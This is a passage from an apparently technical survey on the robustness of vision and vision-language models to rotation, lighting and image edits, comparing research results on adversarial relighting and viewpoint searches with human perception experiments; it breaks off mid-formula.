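Uneven training sets produce a milder form of the problem. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) found in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* that networks are much less invariant for categories with few training images than for those with many, even to changes such as lighting that affect every category alike. Common methods of balancing the training data did not remove the difference.

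*On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (Perin and Deny, 2024) offers a mathematical explanation of why networks that learn rotation from some objects don't apply it to others. Perin and Deny compare the networks to a child who has turned toys over in every direction but has seen heavy furniture from only a few sides. Their experiment used handwritten digits at eight angles, 45 degrees apart. The networks trained on nine of the digits at all eight angles, and on the remaining digit, such as the 5, at every angle except upright.

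A convolutional network, a vision transformer and a simpler network did well on new examples of the poses they had trained on, but considerably worse on upright 5s, which they had not seen in training. More than 1,000 passes through the data did not help, but using more angles did. With enough angles, the networks recognised the upright 5s.

The explanation rests on an approximation. As a network becomes extremely wide, its output approaches a weighted sum over the training pictures:

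score(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

Here k(x, xᵢ) is the similarity between the new picture x and the training picture xᵢ. The network's design fixes this measure in advance, and training only sets the weights aᵢ. When the new picture is an upright 5, training pictures of 5s tilted by 45 degrees count toward the correct label, but an upright 3 or 6 may resemble it more. No term in the sum represents the fact that the other nine digits kept their labels when rotated.

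The network can therefore succeed when the categories look very different from one another, or when neighbouring poses are so close that they outweigh everything else. With 72 angles, for example, the nearest tilted 5 would be only five degrees away. Real networks are not infinitely wide, and their measure of similarity changes during training, but the theory reproduced the failures of ordinary networks on these digits. It also fits Ibrahim and colleagues' finding that only very similar categories benefit.

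### Errors close to correctly labelled views

If models failed only because some views were missing from their training data, training them on evenly distributed views should fix the problem. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) built such a training set in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*. They rendered about half a million pictures of objects in 11 categories, with 1,000 pictures per object. They chose the camera's position uniformly from all directions and also varied its tilt, lens angle and aim, as well as the position, size, aim and colour of one to four lamps. Every object had the same plain surface and every picture had the same background, so models couldn't use either to identify the category.

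They then searched for errors near pictures that a network had labelled correctly. Following the gradient worked badly with so few numbers to adjust, as Engstrom and colleagues had found for flat rotations, so Madan and colleagues used a method of trial and selection that they call CMA-Search. For the camera it works as follows:

1. Take the camera settings of a correctly labelled picture as the centre of the search.
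2. Draw a group of new settings at random around that centre.
3. Render a picture for each and pass it to the network. If the network mislabels one, stop and report it.
4. Otherwise, rank the settings by the network's confidence in the correct label, and favour those where it was lowest.
5. Move the centre towards the favoured settings, reshape the random spread to point in the same direction, and return to step 2.

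The search ran for at most 15 rounds. It counted only settings within the range used for training, so every error was on an image that could have appeared in training. The search over lights worked the same way, without changing the camera.

For 71% of the pictures that ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, labelled correctly, moving the camera slightly caused an error. The average change was 1.83% of the range that the settings could cover. Changing the lights slightly caused an error for 42%, with an average change of 6.52%. Each rate comes from 20 pictures in each of ten repetitions, so differences of a few points between networks mean little.

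Madan and colleagues also plotted the camera positions at which the networks failed on random pictures. No region was clearly worse than the others, and upside-down views were no harder than upright ones. This partly supports the missing-views explanation, because the special difficulty with overturned objects disappeared once the training images no longer favoured upright ones. But the networks still made errors scattered across all angles, and a lack of the views that photographers rarely take cannot explain those.

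### Are most images close to a boundary?

Madan and colleagues favour an explanation that earlier theorists proposed for pixel-level attacks. It treats every possible picture as a point in a space with many dimensions, and the true categories as regions of that space. According to the theory, most points in such a space lie close to a boundary between categories. If a network's learned boundary differs slightly from the true one, there will then be errors close to most of the pictures it classifies correctly.

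A simple example shows how this can happen. Take points with n coordinates, each drawn at random between 0 and 1, and let the category depend on whether the coordinates add up to more than n/2. The typical distance from a point to the boundary between the categories is √(1/12), or about 0.29, for any n. The typical distance between two random points is √(n/6), which grows with n. The boundary is therefore 29% as far away as another random point when n is 6, but only 2.9% as far when n is 600.

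Madan and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data with two categories that occupied separate boxes in 20, 100 or 500 dimensions. Until the training set became very large, networks with over 99% accuracy still made errors near almost every point. Robustness required almost a hundred times as many training points in 100 dimensions as in 20, and in 500 dimensions ten million points were not enough. The errors formed a continuous band along the edge of each category, as the theory predicts. Errors scattered through the interior would have suggested that the networks had learned a needlessly jagged function.

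One of their own results complicates this account. They retrained a robust network in 20 dimensions on the same data but with different initial weights, and the share of points with an error nearby rose to 99%. When they kept the initial weights and used new data, the share was 8%. The true boundary was the same both times, so how close it is cannot by itself determine whether a network is robust.

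The step from boxes to photographs is also large. A chair is still a chair from any camera position, so moving the camera does not cross a true boundary, except perhaps at views where the object becomes unrecognisable. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between two kinds of object is hard to define, and they could not repeat their plots for images. In their image tests, errors were spread over all camera positions, and Engstrom and colleagues' classifier mislabelled photographs at scattered angles. Both results fit a jagged function at least as well as they fit a band of errors along a boundary. CMA-Search shows that errors lie close to correct answers, but it does not show why.

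### How accurate were the networks to begin with?

A more basic objection is that these networks were not good at the task. The table compares their accuracy on random pictures of the training objects with the results of the search. DeiT is a vision transformer designed to learn from fewer images. Zhang designed the anti-aliased networks, and Chaman and Dokmanić designed the grid-choosing ones.

| Network (%) | Accuracy | Error near, camera | Error near, lights |
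|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 58 | 85 | 65 |
| DeiT | 63 | 85 | 51 |
| DeiT, distilled | 64 | 86 | 55 |
| ResNet-18 | 75 | 71 | 42 |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 76 | 58 | 36 |
| Grid-choosing network | 80 | 53 | 25 |
| Anti-aliased network | 82 | 45 | 40 |

If a network mislabels a quarter of all pictures, ten unrelated random pictures have a 94% chance of including at least one error. Finding an error is therefore unsurprising, and the significance of the result depends on how close the errors were. Even their closeness is less surprising if errors make up a quarter of the space and are spread evenly through it.

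The figures in the camera column fall almost exactly in step with rising accuracy, from about 85% for the least accurate networks to 45% for the most accurate. Seven networks are too few to project the trend to an accuracy of 99%, but it gives no reason to expect that a highly accurate recogniser would have errors near most of its correct answers. Madan and colleagues measured how often a highly accurate recogniser has such errors only for the artificial boxes, which are not pictures. They found similar errors for CLIP and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18, using a program that generates a slightly different view from a single photograph, but they showed only selected examples and did not report how often the search succeeded.

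The two shift-tolerant networks had fewer nearby errors than the plain ResNet-18, so aliasing may account for some of the failures. But they were also more accurate, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference is due to reduced aliasing.

Training sampled the views evenly but still did not cover them densely. The camera had ten adjustable settings, and trying two values of each in every combination would take 1,024 pictures, slightly more than each object received, even with the lighting fixed. Other objects in the same category filled some of the gaps, but in Perin and Deny's experiments a network recognised a missing pose only when it had seen very similar ones. Many of the errors that CMA-Search found may therefore still come from missing views, left out because there were too many to cover rather than because a photographer had avoided them.

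## How much does a change of lighting matter?

Strong darkening barely lowered the accuracy of the vision-language models that Saxena and colleagues tested, but Madan and colleagues often caused errors by slightly adjusting the lamps in a rendered scene. The results differ partly because only Madan and colleagues searched for errors. The lighting changes were also different, since darkening a photograph affects every pixel in the same way and moving a lamp does not.

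### One factor or many

For a matt surface, the value that a camera records at a point p is roughly

value(p) = reflectance(p) × light(p)

where reflectance is the share of the incoming light that the surface sends back. The formula applies separately to red, green and blue.

Suppose a mug has a brightness value of 200 and the table behind it 100. Dimming all the lamps by half reduces these to 100 and 50, so the mug is still twice as bright as the table. A program can undo this by multiplying every value by the same factor, which it can estimate from the picture's average brightness. Correcting a colour cast, such as the yellow of an indoor bulb, takes three factors, one each for red, green and blue, which a camera's automatic white balance tries to estimate. Lowering the contrast moves every value towards the average by the same proportion, so one formula can reverse that too.

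Now suppose the lamp moves, so that the mug gets half as much light and the table as much as before. Both now have a value of 100, so the edge between them disappears. Multiplying every pixel value by the same factor can't bring it back. A program would need light(p) at every point, which depends on the shapes of the surfaces, the position of the lamp and whatever stands in between. One photograph often isn't enough to determine light(p), because a dark patch may be either a shadow or dark paint.

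*LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a test for robot-control models, varies four aspects of lighting separately: the colour of the diffuse light, the direction of the light, the strength of highlights, and whether objects cast shadows. Only the change in diffuse colour comes close to the simple case. Shadows create edges that are not the edges of any object, and a highlight adds light on top of the surface colour, sometimes hiding it completely.

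A change that is easy to correct can still cause errors if the network has rarely seen it. Colour inversion, which turns a photograph into its negative, replaces every value v with 255 − v and loses no information. In tests by Saxena and colleagues, inversion lowered models' scores by 10.1 points, while darkening lowered them by 1.6 points on the same questions. Training collections contain many dark photographs but few negatives, so familiarity probably explains much of the models' tolerance for darkening.

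### Brightness, contrast and compression

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, tested four CLIP models and two DINOv2 models on nine common edits. The contrast edit kept between 30% and 70% of each pixel's difference from the average, and the JPEG quality setting ranged from 30 to 70. The table shows how much accuracy fell for two of the models, on ImageNet and on a collection of food photographs. CLIP classified the pictures by matching them to category names, while DINOv2 used a small classifier trained on top of it.

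| Loss of accuracy (points) | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, food | DINOv2, food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Brightness | 2.1 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| JPEG compression | 3.3 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Out-of-focus blur | 8.3 | 4.4 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| Glass blur | 9.4 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 6.8 |

Both models lost more accuracy to blur than to changes in brightness or contrast in every column. The paper calls the six models "generally non-robust", which is fair for blur but too strong for brightness and contrast.

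That verdict also rests on a second measure, which needs no labels. It compares the descriptions that a model f computes from differently edited copies of one image:

radius(x) = min over c of maxₖ ‖f(P(x, k)) − c‖

Here P(x, k) is the image x edited at setting k, and c is the centre of the smallest ball that holds all the descriptions. A radius of 0 means the edit never changes the description, and the largest possible radius is 1. Under JPEG compression, the average radius on ImageNet was 0.084 for a large CLIP model and 0.038 for a DINOv2 model of the same size. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew, so the radius can predict which images an edit will harm. The larger CLIP models were generally less stable than the smaller ones, but the larger DINOv2 model was more stable than the smaller one.

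Liu, Jiang and colleagues then retrained CLIP to give an image and its compressed copy similar descriptions. A second term in the training objective, weighted by λ, kept the descriptions of unedited images close to the original model's. With λ at 0, the radius shrank to 0.01, but ImageNet accuracy fell to 0.16%, barely above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 categories. The model had evidently become stable by describing nearly all images alike. With λ at 1, the radius was 0.06 and accuracy was 68.0%, compared with 68.4% before retraining.

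### Very dark scenes

Dimming is no longer a simple change when little light reaches the camera, because the sensor's noise doesn't shrink in proportion to the signal. Multiplying the pixel values to restore the brightness also amplifies the noise.

*LCLA* (2026) tested how lighting affects a system that finds its way through a room by following instructions in words. With CLIP as its image encoder, the system succeeded 62.5% of the time in the room's default light, between 59.6% and 63.9% in low, high and very high light, and 53.8% in very low light. With SigLIP, a stronger encoder, success fell from 77.1% in default light to 64.6% in very low light, which was a larger drop than with CLIP but still a higher success rate.

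The losses can be worse at night. In *SynDORBench* (2026), many vision-language models easily reached an F1 score of 0.8 in daytime scenes, but none did in night scenes. The F1 score accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Night-vision enhancement restored only part of the lost performance, as one would expect if the images had never captured some of the detail.

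### Searching for harmful light

To study light that varies across a scene, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, developed the Illumination Transformation Attack. It places several point lights on a photograph. The brightness that light i contributes at a point z is

Fᵢ(z) = Iᵢ · exp(−‖z − (xᵢ, yᵢ)‖² / (2rᵢ²))

where (xᵢ, yᵢ) is the centre of the light, Iᵢ its intensity and rᵢ its spread. This is a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve. At a distance of r from the centre the brightness has fallen to 61% of its peak, and at 2r to 14%. The total is the sum over all the lights,

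F(z) = F₁(z) + F₂(z) + … + F_N(z)

The main experiments used three lights, so twelve numbers describe the whole pattern.

The formula gives a pattern with no depth, so it can't determine where a chair should cast a shadow. A relighting model called IC-Light fills in such shadows by repainting the photograph to fit the requested light. It is a diffusion model, which generates a picture by removing noise step by step.

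Following the gradient through IC-Light is impractical, so the search proceeds by trial and selection, much like CMA-Search, and favours the light patterns that most reduce the model's probability for the correct label. Two penalties restrain it. The first grows as the relit picture departs from the original, and is computed from the responses of a separate network:

Σₗ ‖fₗ(X) − fₗ(X′)‖²

where fₗ is that network's response at layer l, X the original and X′ the relit picture. The second penalty keeps the lights from collapsing into a single spot.

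Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested four versions of CLIP on 300 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. For comparison, they also relit the photographs with lighting patterns chosen at random rather than by search.

| Accuracy (%) | Untouched | Random relighting | Optimised relighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, base size | 97 | 71 | 46 |
| Meta-CLIP, large | 98 | 81 | 64 |
| OpenAI CLIP, large | 93 | 67 | 51 |
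| EVA-CLIP, giant | 98 | 93 | 84 |

Models with more parameters may be slightly more resilient to lighting changes. The largest model's performance fell the least, but Meta-CLIP and OpenAI's CLIP have the same design and size and still differ by 13 points under optimised relighting, so training data must matter too.

Models that answer questions in words also did worse on the relit pictures, even though the search had targeted only image encoders. LLaVA-1.6 answered 64% of questions correctly on the original photographs, 50% after random relighting and 43% after optimised relighting. BLIP-2 scored 63%, 48% and 38% with one image encoder, and 54%, 51% and 33% with another.

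The search therefore accounts for only part of the damage. Random relighting already caused about half of OpenCLIP's loss and two thirds of LLaVA-1.6's.

### Did the relighting change more than the light?

A large drop in accuracy after random relighting could mean that ordinary changes of light cause errors, or that IC-Light damages the photographs. IC-Light is a diffusion model that redraws the whole picture, so it may blur a small object, alter a texture or turn one thing into another. An error on such a picture would not be evidence about the effect of lighting.

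Liu, Ruan and colleagues argue that relighting left the content of the pictures unchanged, and they support this with examples. They also had GPT-4o, a vision-language model, rate how natural the pictures looked on a four-point scale. The originals averaged 3.65, the randomly relit pictures between 2.24 and 2.56, and those with optimised lighting between 2.11 and 2.17. Most of this large drop came from relighting itself rather than from optimising the lighting. The scores also don't measure whether the objects were still recognisable, which would have to be tested by asking people to name the objects in the relit pictures.

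EVA-CLIP still recognised 93% of its randomly relit photographs, so the object must have remained recognisable in most of them. OpenCLIP's fall to 71% under random relighting is therefore probably mostly a real weakness. The optimised pictures are harder to interpret, because a search for lighting that causes errors will also favour any pattern that makes IC-Light distort the object. A useful control would be to pass each photograph through IC-Light without changing the light, and subtract any resulting loss of accuracy from the loss measured under relighting.

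### Coloured light on real objects

Testing with real lamps avoids the problem of a relighting model. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) projected a small coloured triangle of light onto everyday objects and filmed the objects, varying the triangle's position, size, shape and colour.

They first tested a digital version on the same COCO photographs. Although the triangle covered at most about 5% of a square picture, accuracy fell to 29% for OpenCLIP, 23% for Meta-CLIP, 36% for EVA-CLIP and 11% for OpenAI's CLIP, far below the figures for optimised relighting. But the digital triangle is a half-transparent patch of colour laid over the picture, so these figures are closer to what a translucent sticker would do than to the effect of real light. The patch washes out whatever is underneath. A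 red one, for example, turns a black object dark red, which a red lamp wouldn't do.

In the physical test, vision-language models mistook a backpack for a vase and a computer mouse for a remote control, and described a bowl on a shelf as "a coffee table with a built-in sink". A patch of real light can cause such errors, but Zhao and colleagues present mostly selected examples, so it is unclear how often they happen. OpenAI's CLIP had the lowest accuracy in the digital test, yet the projected light fooled it less often than it fooled EVA-CLIP or OpenCLIP. Digital results therefore seem to be a poor guide to which models will handle real light well.

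Uniform light can still cause errors if its colour is strong enough. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) reports tests of several robot-control models with the workspace lit in blue, red, pink, green or warm white. All of them did notably worse on two tasks that required picking out particular blocks by appearance. Three correction factors cannot repair this, because a blue block reflects almost no red light and so looks much like a black one under a pure red lamp.

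### Robots under a spotlight

*Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026) studied robot control in more detail. Its test framework, FLARE, adds one spotlight to a simulated workspace and varies six numbers: three for the colour of the light, and one each for its intensity, its height and the width of its beam. An automatic search looks for the setting that makes the robot arm stray furthest from its normal path and fail at its task. Unlike the relighting attack, which tailored the light to each photograph, FLARE uses one setting for a whole set of tasks.

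The main model, SmolVLA, was trained under fixed lighting. The table gives success rates on three sets of tasks for this model and for a second version trained on images with randomly altered colours.

| Success rate (%) | Ordinary light | Random spotlight | Worst spotlight found | Grey images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial tasks, standard | 81.2 | 15.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Spatial tasks, altered colours | 79.4 | 77.4 | 78.8 | 80.1 |
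| Object tasks, standard | 89.4 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Object tasks, altered colours | 89.8 | 91.6 | 93.2 | 90.5 |
| Longer tasks, standard | 58.4 | 22.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Longer tasks, altered colours | 50.2 | 49.2 | 47.2 | 47.8 |

For the standard model, the worst spotlight made every attempt fail, and the arm strayed by up to 115.5 centimetres. The success rate of a larger model, OpenVLA, fell from 84.0% to 1.6% on the spatial tasks. Random spotlights were nearly as harmful, which again shows that the failures don't depend on a clever search. But these spotlights could have any colour and a wide range of intensities, so they varied much more than the light in a normal room.

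The simulator rendered shadows and reflections in every test but not during training. In ordinary light, SmolVLA still succeeded 81.2% of the time on the spatial tasks, so their presence alone can't explain the collapse.

### Robust to light, blind to colour

The usual remedy is to alter the training images at random. Watanabe and colleagues shifted the images' hue (the position of a colour on the colour wheel) by any amount, and also varied saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. Judging by the spotlight tests alone, this solved the problem, because the worst spotlight found did this model hardly any more harm than a random one.

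The last column of the table shows that the retrained model had stopped using colour. When Watanabe and colleagues removed all colour from the images, the standard model failed almost completely, but the retrained model did as well as before. Ignoring colour was sensible during training, because a red bowl could appear green or blue from one image to the next, and the simulated tasks rarely required telling apart objects that differed only in colour. The tests in simulation therefore could not reveal that the model had lost the ability to use colour.

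To expose it, Watanabe and colleagues gave a real robot arm a task that depended on colour, picking up a red or a blue ball as instructed. They compared the two kinds of training with a third, ChromaGuard, which makes the same random changes except to hue. They also repeated the experiment with a second model, π0.5. Each figure comes from 80 trials and has a margin of error of about 7 to 11 points.

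| Success with red and blue balls (%) | SmolVLA, ordinary light | SmolVLA, spotlight | π0.5, ordinary light | π0.5, spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 78.8 | 21.3 | 47.5 | 18.8 |
| All colours altered | 48.8 | 37.5 | 40.0 | 47.5 |
| ChromaGuard | 95.0 | 88.8 | 51.3 | 55.0 |

A robot that ignored colour but always grasped a ball would succeed about half the time. With all colours altered, SmolVLA succeeded at close to that rate even in ordinary light, and in 90% of its failures it took the wrong ball. With ChromaGuard, it never took the wrong ball in ordinary light.

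Keeping the hue unchanged in training did not make the robot more vulnerable to the spotlight. In a task with only one ball, where colour didn't matter, SmolVLA succeeded 67.5% of the time under the spotlight after either form of altered training, compared with 0% after standard training. This is a little surprising, since a coloured spotlight shifts hues and ChromaGuard never trains on such shifts. The cameras' automatic white balance may have removed part of the colour cast, or changes in brightness and saturation may have caused most of the original failures. The second explanation fits a further test, in which SmolVLA trained with only small changes in brightness and saturation and succeeded 45.0% of the time under the spotlight, about half as often as with large changes.

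ChromaGuard works less well for colours that share a hue. Red and pink differ mainly in saturation and brightness, which the training deliberately makes unreliable. With red and pink objects, SmolVLA succeeded in 82.5% of trials in ordinary light and 72.5% under the spotlight. In every failure under the spotlight, it took the wrong object.

For π0.5, ChromaGuard restored performance under the spotlight, but only to about 50%. Even after standard training, the model chose the wrong colour in most of its failures. Watanabe and colleagues tentatively attribute this to its earlier pretraining. ChromaGuard preserves hue, which can protect a model's ability to tell colours apart, but π0.5 had little of that ability to begin with.

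## Do people really ignore these changes?

Most studies of these failures assume that a person would still answer correctly, but few test this on people. The assumption also combines three claims: that people don't notice the change, that they notice it but can still name the object, and that naming it takes no extra effort.

People do not notice a one-pixel shift or the smooth distortions of Xiao and colleagues, but anyone can see that a picture rotated by 30 degrees is crooked. For rotations, the relevant questions are whether people still recognise the object and how much longer they need. Psychologists measured both long before researchers tested image models on rotated ImageNet photographs.

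### Tilted drawings take longer to name

Jolicoeur (1985), in *The time to name disoriented natural objects*, showed 16 students watercolour drawings of 36 objects at six orientations, 60 degrees apart, and timed how quickly they named each one. When the students saw a drawing for the first time, they took 129 milliseconds longer to name it if it was upside down than if it was upright, and the delay grew roughly linearly with the angle. Error rates ranged from 3.0% to 5.0% and showed no trend across the angles, even though errors included trials on which a student hesitated aloud before saying the name.

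Other students named black-and-white outline drawings, and a turn of 120 degrees slowed them by 280 milliseconds, compared with 102 for the watercolours. Colour may have helped with the watercolours, because it stays the same when a picture turns. In another naming experiment, reported in *Orientation Sensitivity at Different Stages of Object Processing*, the delay was 0.67 milliseconds per degree, again with no effect on accuracy. If the rate is the same for small angles, a 30-degree tilt would slow a person by about 20 milliseconds.

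This steady rise differs from the scattered failures of Engstrom and colleagues' classifier. Averaging over many people and drawings would smooth out scattered errors, but people made few errors at any angle.

Practice reduced the delay, but only for the drawings that people had practised. In a further experiment by Jolicoeur, 36 students named one set of drawings five times and then switched to a new set, and the full delay returned. Networks have a similar limitation, since training them on rotated copies of some objects often does little to help them recognise other objects when rotated. But networks often get those other objects wrong, whereas people just take a fraction of a second longer to name the new drawings.

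### Do people turn the picture in their heads?

A delay that grows with the angle suggests that people imagine the object turning until it is upright. The idea comes from Shepard and Metzler's *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (1971). They showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings, each of an arm-like object built from ten cubes, and asked whether the two drawings showed the same shape. In the pairs that differed, one object was the mirror image of the other, so people could not tell them apart by spotting a single odd feature.

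For matching pairs, people took about one second when the two objects had the same orientation and four to six seconds when they were 180 degrees apart. The time rose almost linearly with the angle, by about one second for every 60 degrees on average. People took no longer when the object was turned in depth than when the flat drawing was turned, although turning in depth changes the picture far more. All eight participants said they had imagined rotating one object to line it up with the other.

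Matching two unfamiliar shapes is a different and much slower task than naming a familiar one. A delay of 129 milliseconds for half a turn would mean a speed of about 1,400 degrees per second. Jolicoeur therefore made a closer comparison, asking students whether tilted drawings of ordinary objects would face left or right if they were upright. For turns of up to 120 degrees, the delay grew as fast as it had when other students named the same objects for the first time. At 180 degrees, naming was quicker than the trend predicted, while errors in the left-right task jumped to 18.8%.

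Equal delays don't prove that the same process causes them, and Jolicoeur later helped find evidence that it doesn't. In *The influence of perceived rotary motion on the recognition of rotated objects*, Jolicoeur, Corballis and Lawson made the pictures turn or appear to turn. If people rotate an object mentally, seeing it move should speed them up or slow them down, depending on the direction. The motion had this effect in the left-right task but didn't affect naming times.

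There is also a logical difficulty, which *An analysis of visual masking, with a defense of 'Stopped Processing'* sets out. Someone who has not yet identified an object doesn't know which way to turn it. Suppose they pick a direction at random. For an object tilted by θ degrees, they turn it through θ half the time and through 360 − θ the other half, and the average is

(θ + 360 − θ) / 2 = 180

whatever the tilt. The average delay should then not rise with the angle at all. The paper suggests that the extra time comes after recognition, perhaps from double-checking the orientation of an object that the person has already identified. This argument is good but not conclusive, because legs or a flat base might show which way is up before a person knows what the object is.

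Some neurological patients can recognise objects without knowing how they are oriented. *Interpreting the orientation of objects* describes a case from 1917 of a man known as Z., who had extensive damage towards the back of both sides of his brain. He could not tell an "n" from a "u", or which way a hand was pointing, but he easily recognised objects that were upside down. If recognition always required mentally turning the object upright, he should have failed. However, the testing was not up to modern standards. The test of upside-down faces apparently relied on a portrait of the Kaiser, which Z. might have recognised from other details.

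### Upside-down faces

People recognize faces less accurately, as well as more slowly, when the picture is turned. In *Looking at Upside-Down Faces*, Yin (1969) had 26 volunteers study pictures for three seconds each, then showed them pairs of one old and one new picture and asked which they had seen. The table gives the average number of errors in 12 pairs, where guessing would produce six.

| Errors in 12 pairs | Upright | Upside down |
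|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.89 | 4.35 |
| Houses | 2.23 | 3.42 |
| Airplanes | 3.65 | 3.85 |
| Stick figures in motion | 2.35 | 3.27 |

Faces were the easiest material to remember upright and the hardest upside down. Memory for faces might have fallen the most only because it started highest, so Yin repeated the test with drawings of faces and of period costumes. The costumes were easier to remember than the faces when upright, but turning the pictures upside down still harmed memory for faces more.

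People can also overlook large changes in an upside-down face. *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks* describes the Thatcher illusion, in which the eyes and mouth of a portrait are flipped relative to the rest of the face. Viewers spot this almost immediately when the portrait is upright but often miss it when the portrait is upside down.

Experience probably explains much of the effect. Diamond and Carey (1986), in *Why Faces Are and Are Not Special*, found that faces are not the only things so vulnerable to inversion, and they attribute this to expertise. Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026), in *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, tested the role of experience by controlling how many faces a neural network saw in training. The more upright faces it had seen, the more inversion harmed its recognition. People and networks thus seem to share a weakness that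 comes from seeing a kind of object almost always the same way up.

People can still see that an upside-down face is a face, but Yin's test required them to tell one face from another. Rotation affects people more when the task requires a finer distinction. It slows them much less when they only have to decide that a tilted animal is a dog than when they have to decide that it is a collie. ImageNet has over a hundred categories for dog breeds, so it is unfair to compare a network's mistakes among those breeds with a person's ability to see that the animal is a dog.

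### People and networks with the same sixteen choices

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) removed that unfairness by grouping ImageNet categories into 16 everyday ones, such as dog, car and chair. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of visual noise that interferes with further processing in the brain, and then clicked on one of the 16 categories. Each of the twelve experiments tested one kind of change to the pictures, usually with five or six people. Three networks trained on ImageNet classified the same pictures.

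People and networks did about equally well when the pictures lost their colour or had false colours. People did slightly better at low contrast, and better by a wider margin on pictures with noise, blur or a rotation of 90, 180 or 270 degrees. As the pictures got worse, the networks' answers became concentrated in a few categories, and one network classified almost every picture with heavy noise as a bottle. People continued to use all 16 categories about equally.

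Networks trained on one of these changes handled it better than people did, so their architecture did not prevent them from learning it. Yet a network that had learned to handle eight kinds of change scored only 11% to 14% on a kind of noise missing from its training, where guessing gives about 6%. The people had not practised on these exact distortions either.

### Fifty-one objects in unusual poses

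Abbas and Deny had compared networks with people on unusual poses only by looking through the networks' mistakes. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024; journal version 2025) compared networks with actual viewers in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*. They rendered 51 objects without a background, each from a different ImageNet category, and rotated each one in three dimensions. The test had 147 pictures, 51 upright and 96 rotated.

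The 24 viewers chose between two names for each object. Twelve saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other twelve for 150 milliseconds. A flickering checkerboard then replaced the picture, and the two names appeared. Everyone then answered again for the same pictures with no time limit, taking two seconds on average. Five networks that only classify images and seven models trained on both images and text were tested on the same choices.

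| Correct (%) | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image-only networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |

Guessing gives 50% here, so the scores understate how much hurried people missed. If people recognise a share q of the objects and guess the rest, they score q + (1 − q)/2. On that assumption, people at 40 milliseconds recognised about 80% of the upright objects (a score of 90.2%) and about half as many, 40%, of the rotated ones (69.8%).

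Many of the views that people failed to recognise when hurried had the object's long axis pointing towards the viewer, as when a corkscrew appears end-on. Others hid an identifying part, such as the face of a watch. This fits an earlier finding by Lawson, Humphreys and Jolicoeur, in *The Combined Effects of Plane Disorientation and Foreshortening on Picture Naming*, that tilting an object in the picture plane and foreshortening it each made it harder to name. Neither effect increased the other.

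Gemini scored almost as well as people who had unlimited time, but the reason is unclear. It may have used the two names it was given to reinterpret the picture, as people can but image-only networks can't. It may also have trained on more rotated objects, or on the test objects themselves, which were available online. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about newer ones.

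### Did the choice of pictures favour people?

Ollikka and colleagues selected the pictures using one network, the Noisy Student EfficientNet that had done best in Abbas and Deny's tests. They gave it 180 random rotations of each object and kept one that it labelled correctly and, where possible, one that it mislabelled. It made no mistakes on six objects, which left 45 mislabelled pictures and 51 correctly labelled ones. They left EfficientNet out of the comparison, but different networks often mislabel the same pictures.

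As a control, they scored the two groups of rotated pictures separately. The five image-only networks averaged 54.2% on the pictures that had fooled EfficientNet and 80.0% on the others. People with unlimited time scored nearly 100% on both, so they still beat the networks on the pictures that had not fooled EfficientNet, though by less. The gap between people and networks might also be smaller in ordinary use than the main result suggests. Pictures that fooled EfficientNet made up 47% of the rotated ones in the test, but its accuracy in Abbas and Deny's experiment was only 14.5 points lower on unusual poses. If it failed on about 14.5% of random poses, the five networks would average roughly 76% on a random sample, compared with 67.1% in the test.

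The control does not remove a second bias, which arises because EfficientNet also supplied the wrong names. When it labelled a picture correctly, the wrong name was usually its second-ranked label. Viewers therefore had to choose between pairs such as cannon and hourglass, or canoe and hair slide. A network may confuse such objects, but a person can tell them apart from a glimpse of their overall shape. In *The effects of plane rotation on the recognition of brief masked pictures* (1998), rotation harmed people's recognition more when the wrong answers looked like the right one. The 98.9% therefore measures how well people choose between two often dissimilar things, and they might do worse if they had to name the objects unaided.

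Viewers had also seen every picture once, briefly, before the untimed test. Ollikka and colleagues consider the advantage from this earlier viewing negligible because the untimed task was so easy. Jolicoeur's students got faster at drawings they had already seen, but they made few errors even the first time, which supports that judgement.

### Different mistakes at the same accuracy

People who saw rotated objects for 40 milliseconds were about as accurate as the image-only networks. This match is largely a coincidence, because a slightly longer or shorter exposure would have given a different score. Ollikka and colleagues had used pilot tests to choose viewing times that would keep scores between guessing and perfection. The match is therefore little evidence that the networks resemble the first moments of human vision.

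A better test is whether people and networks fail on the same pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure for this called error consistency. Two viewers i and j, human or machine, with accuracies pᵢ and pⱼ will sometimes be right or wrong together by chance. If their errors are unrelated, this happens on a share of pictures equal to

c_exp = pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ)

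Let c_obs be the share on which they really are both right or both wrong. Error consistency is then

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

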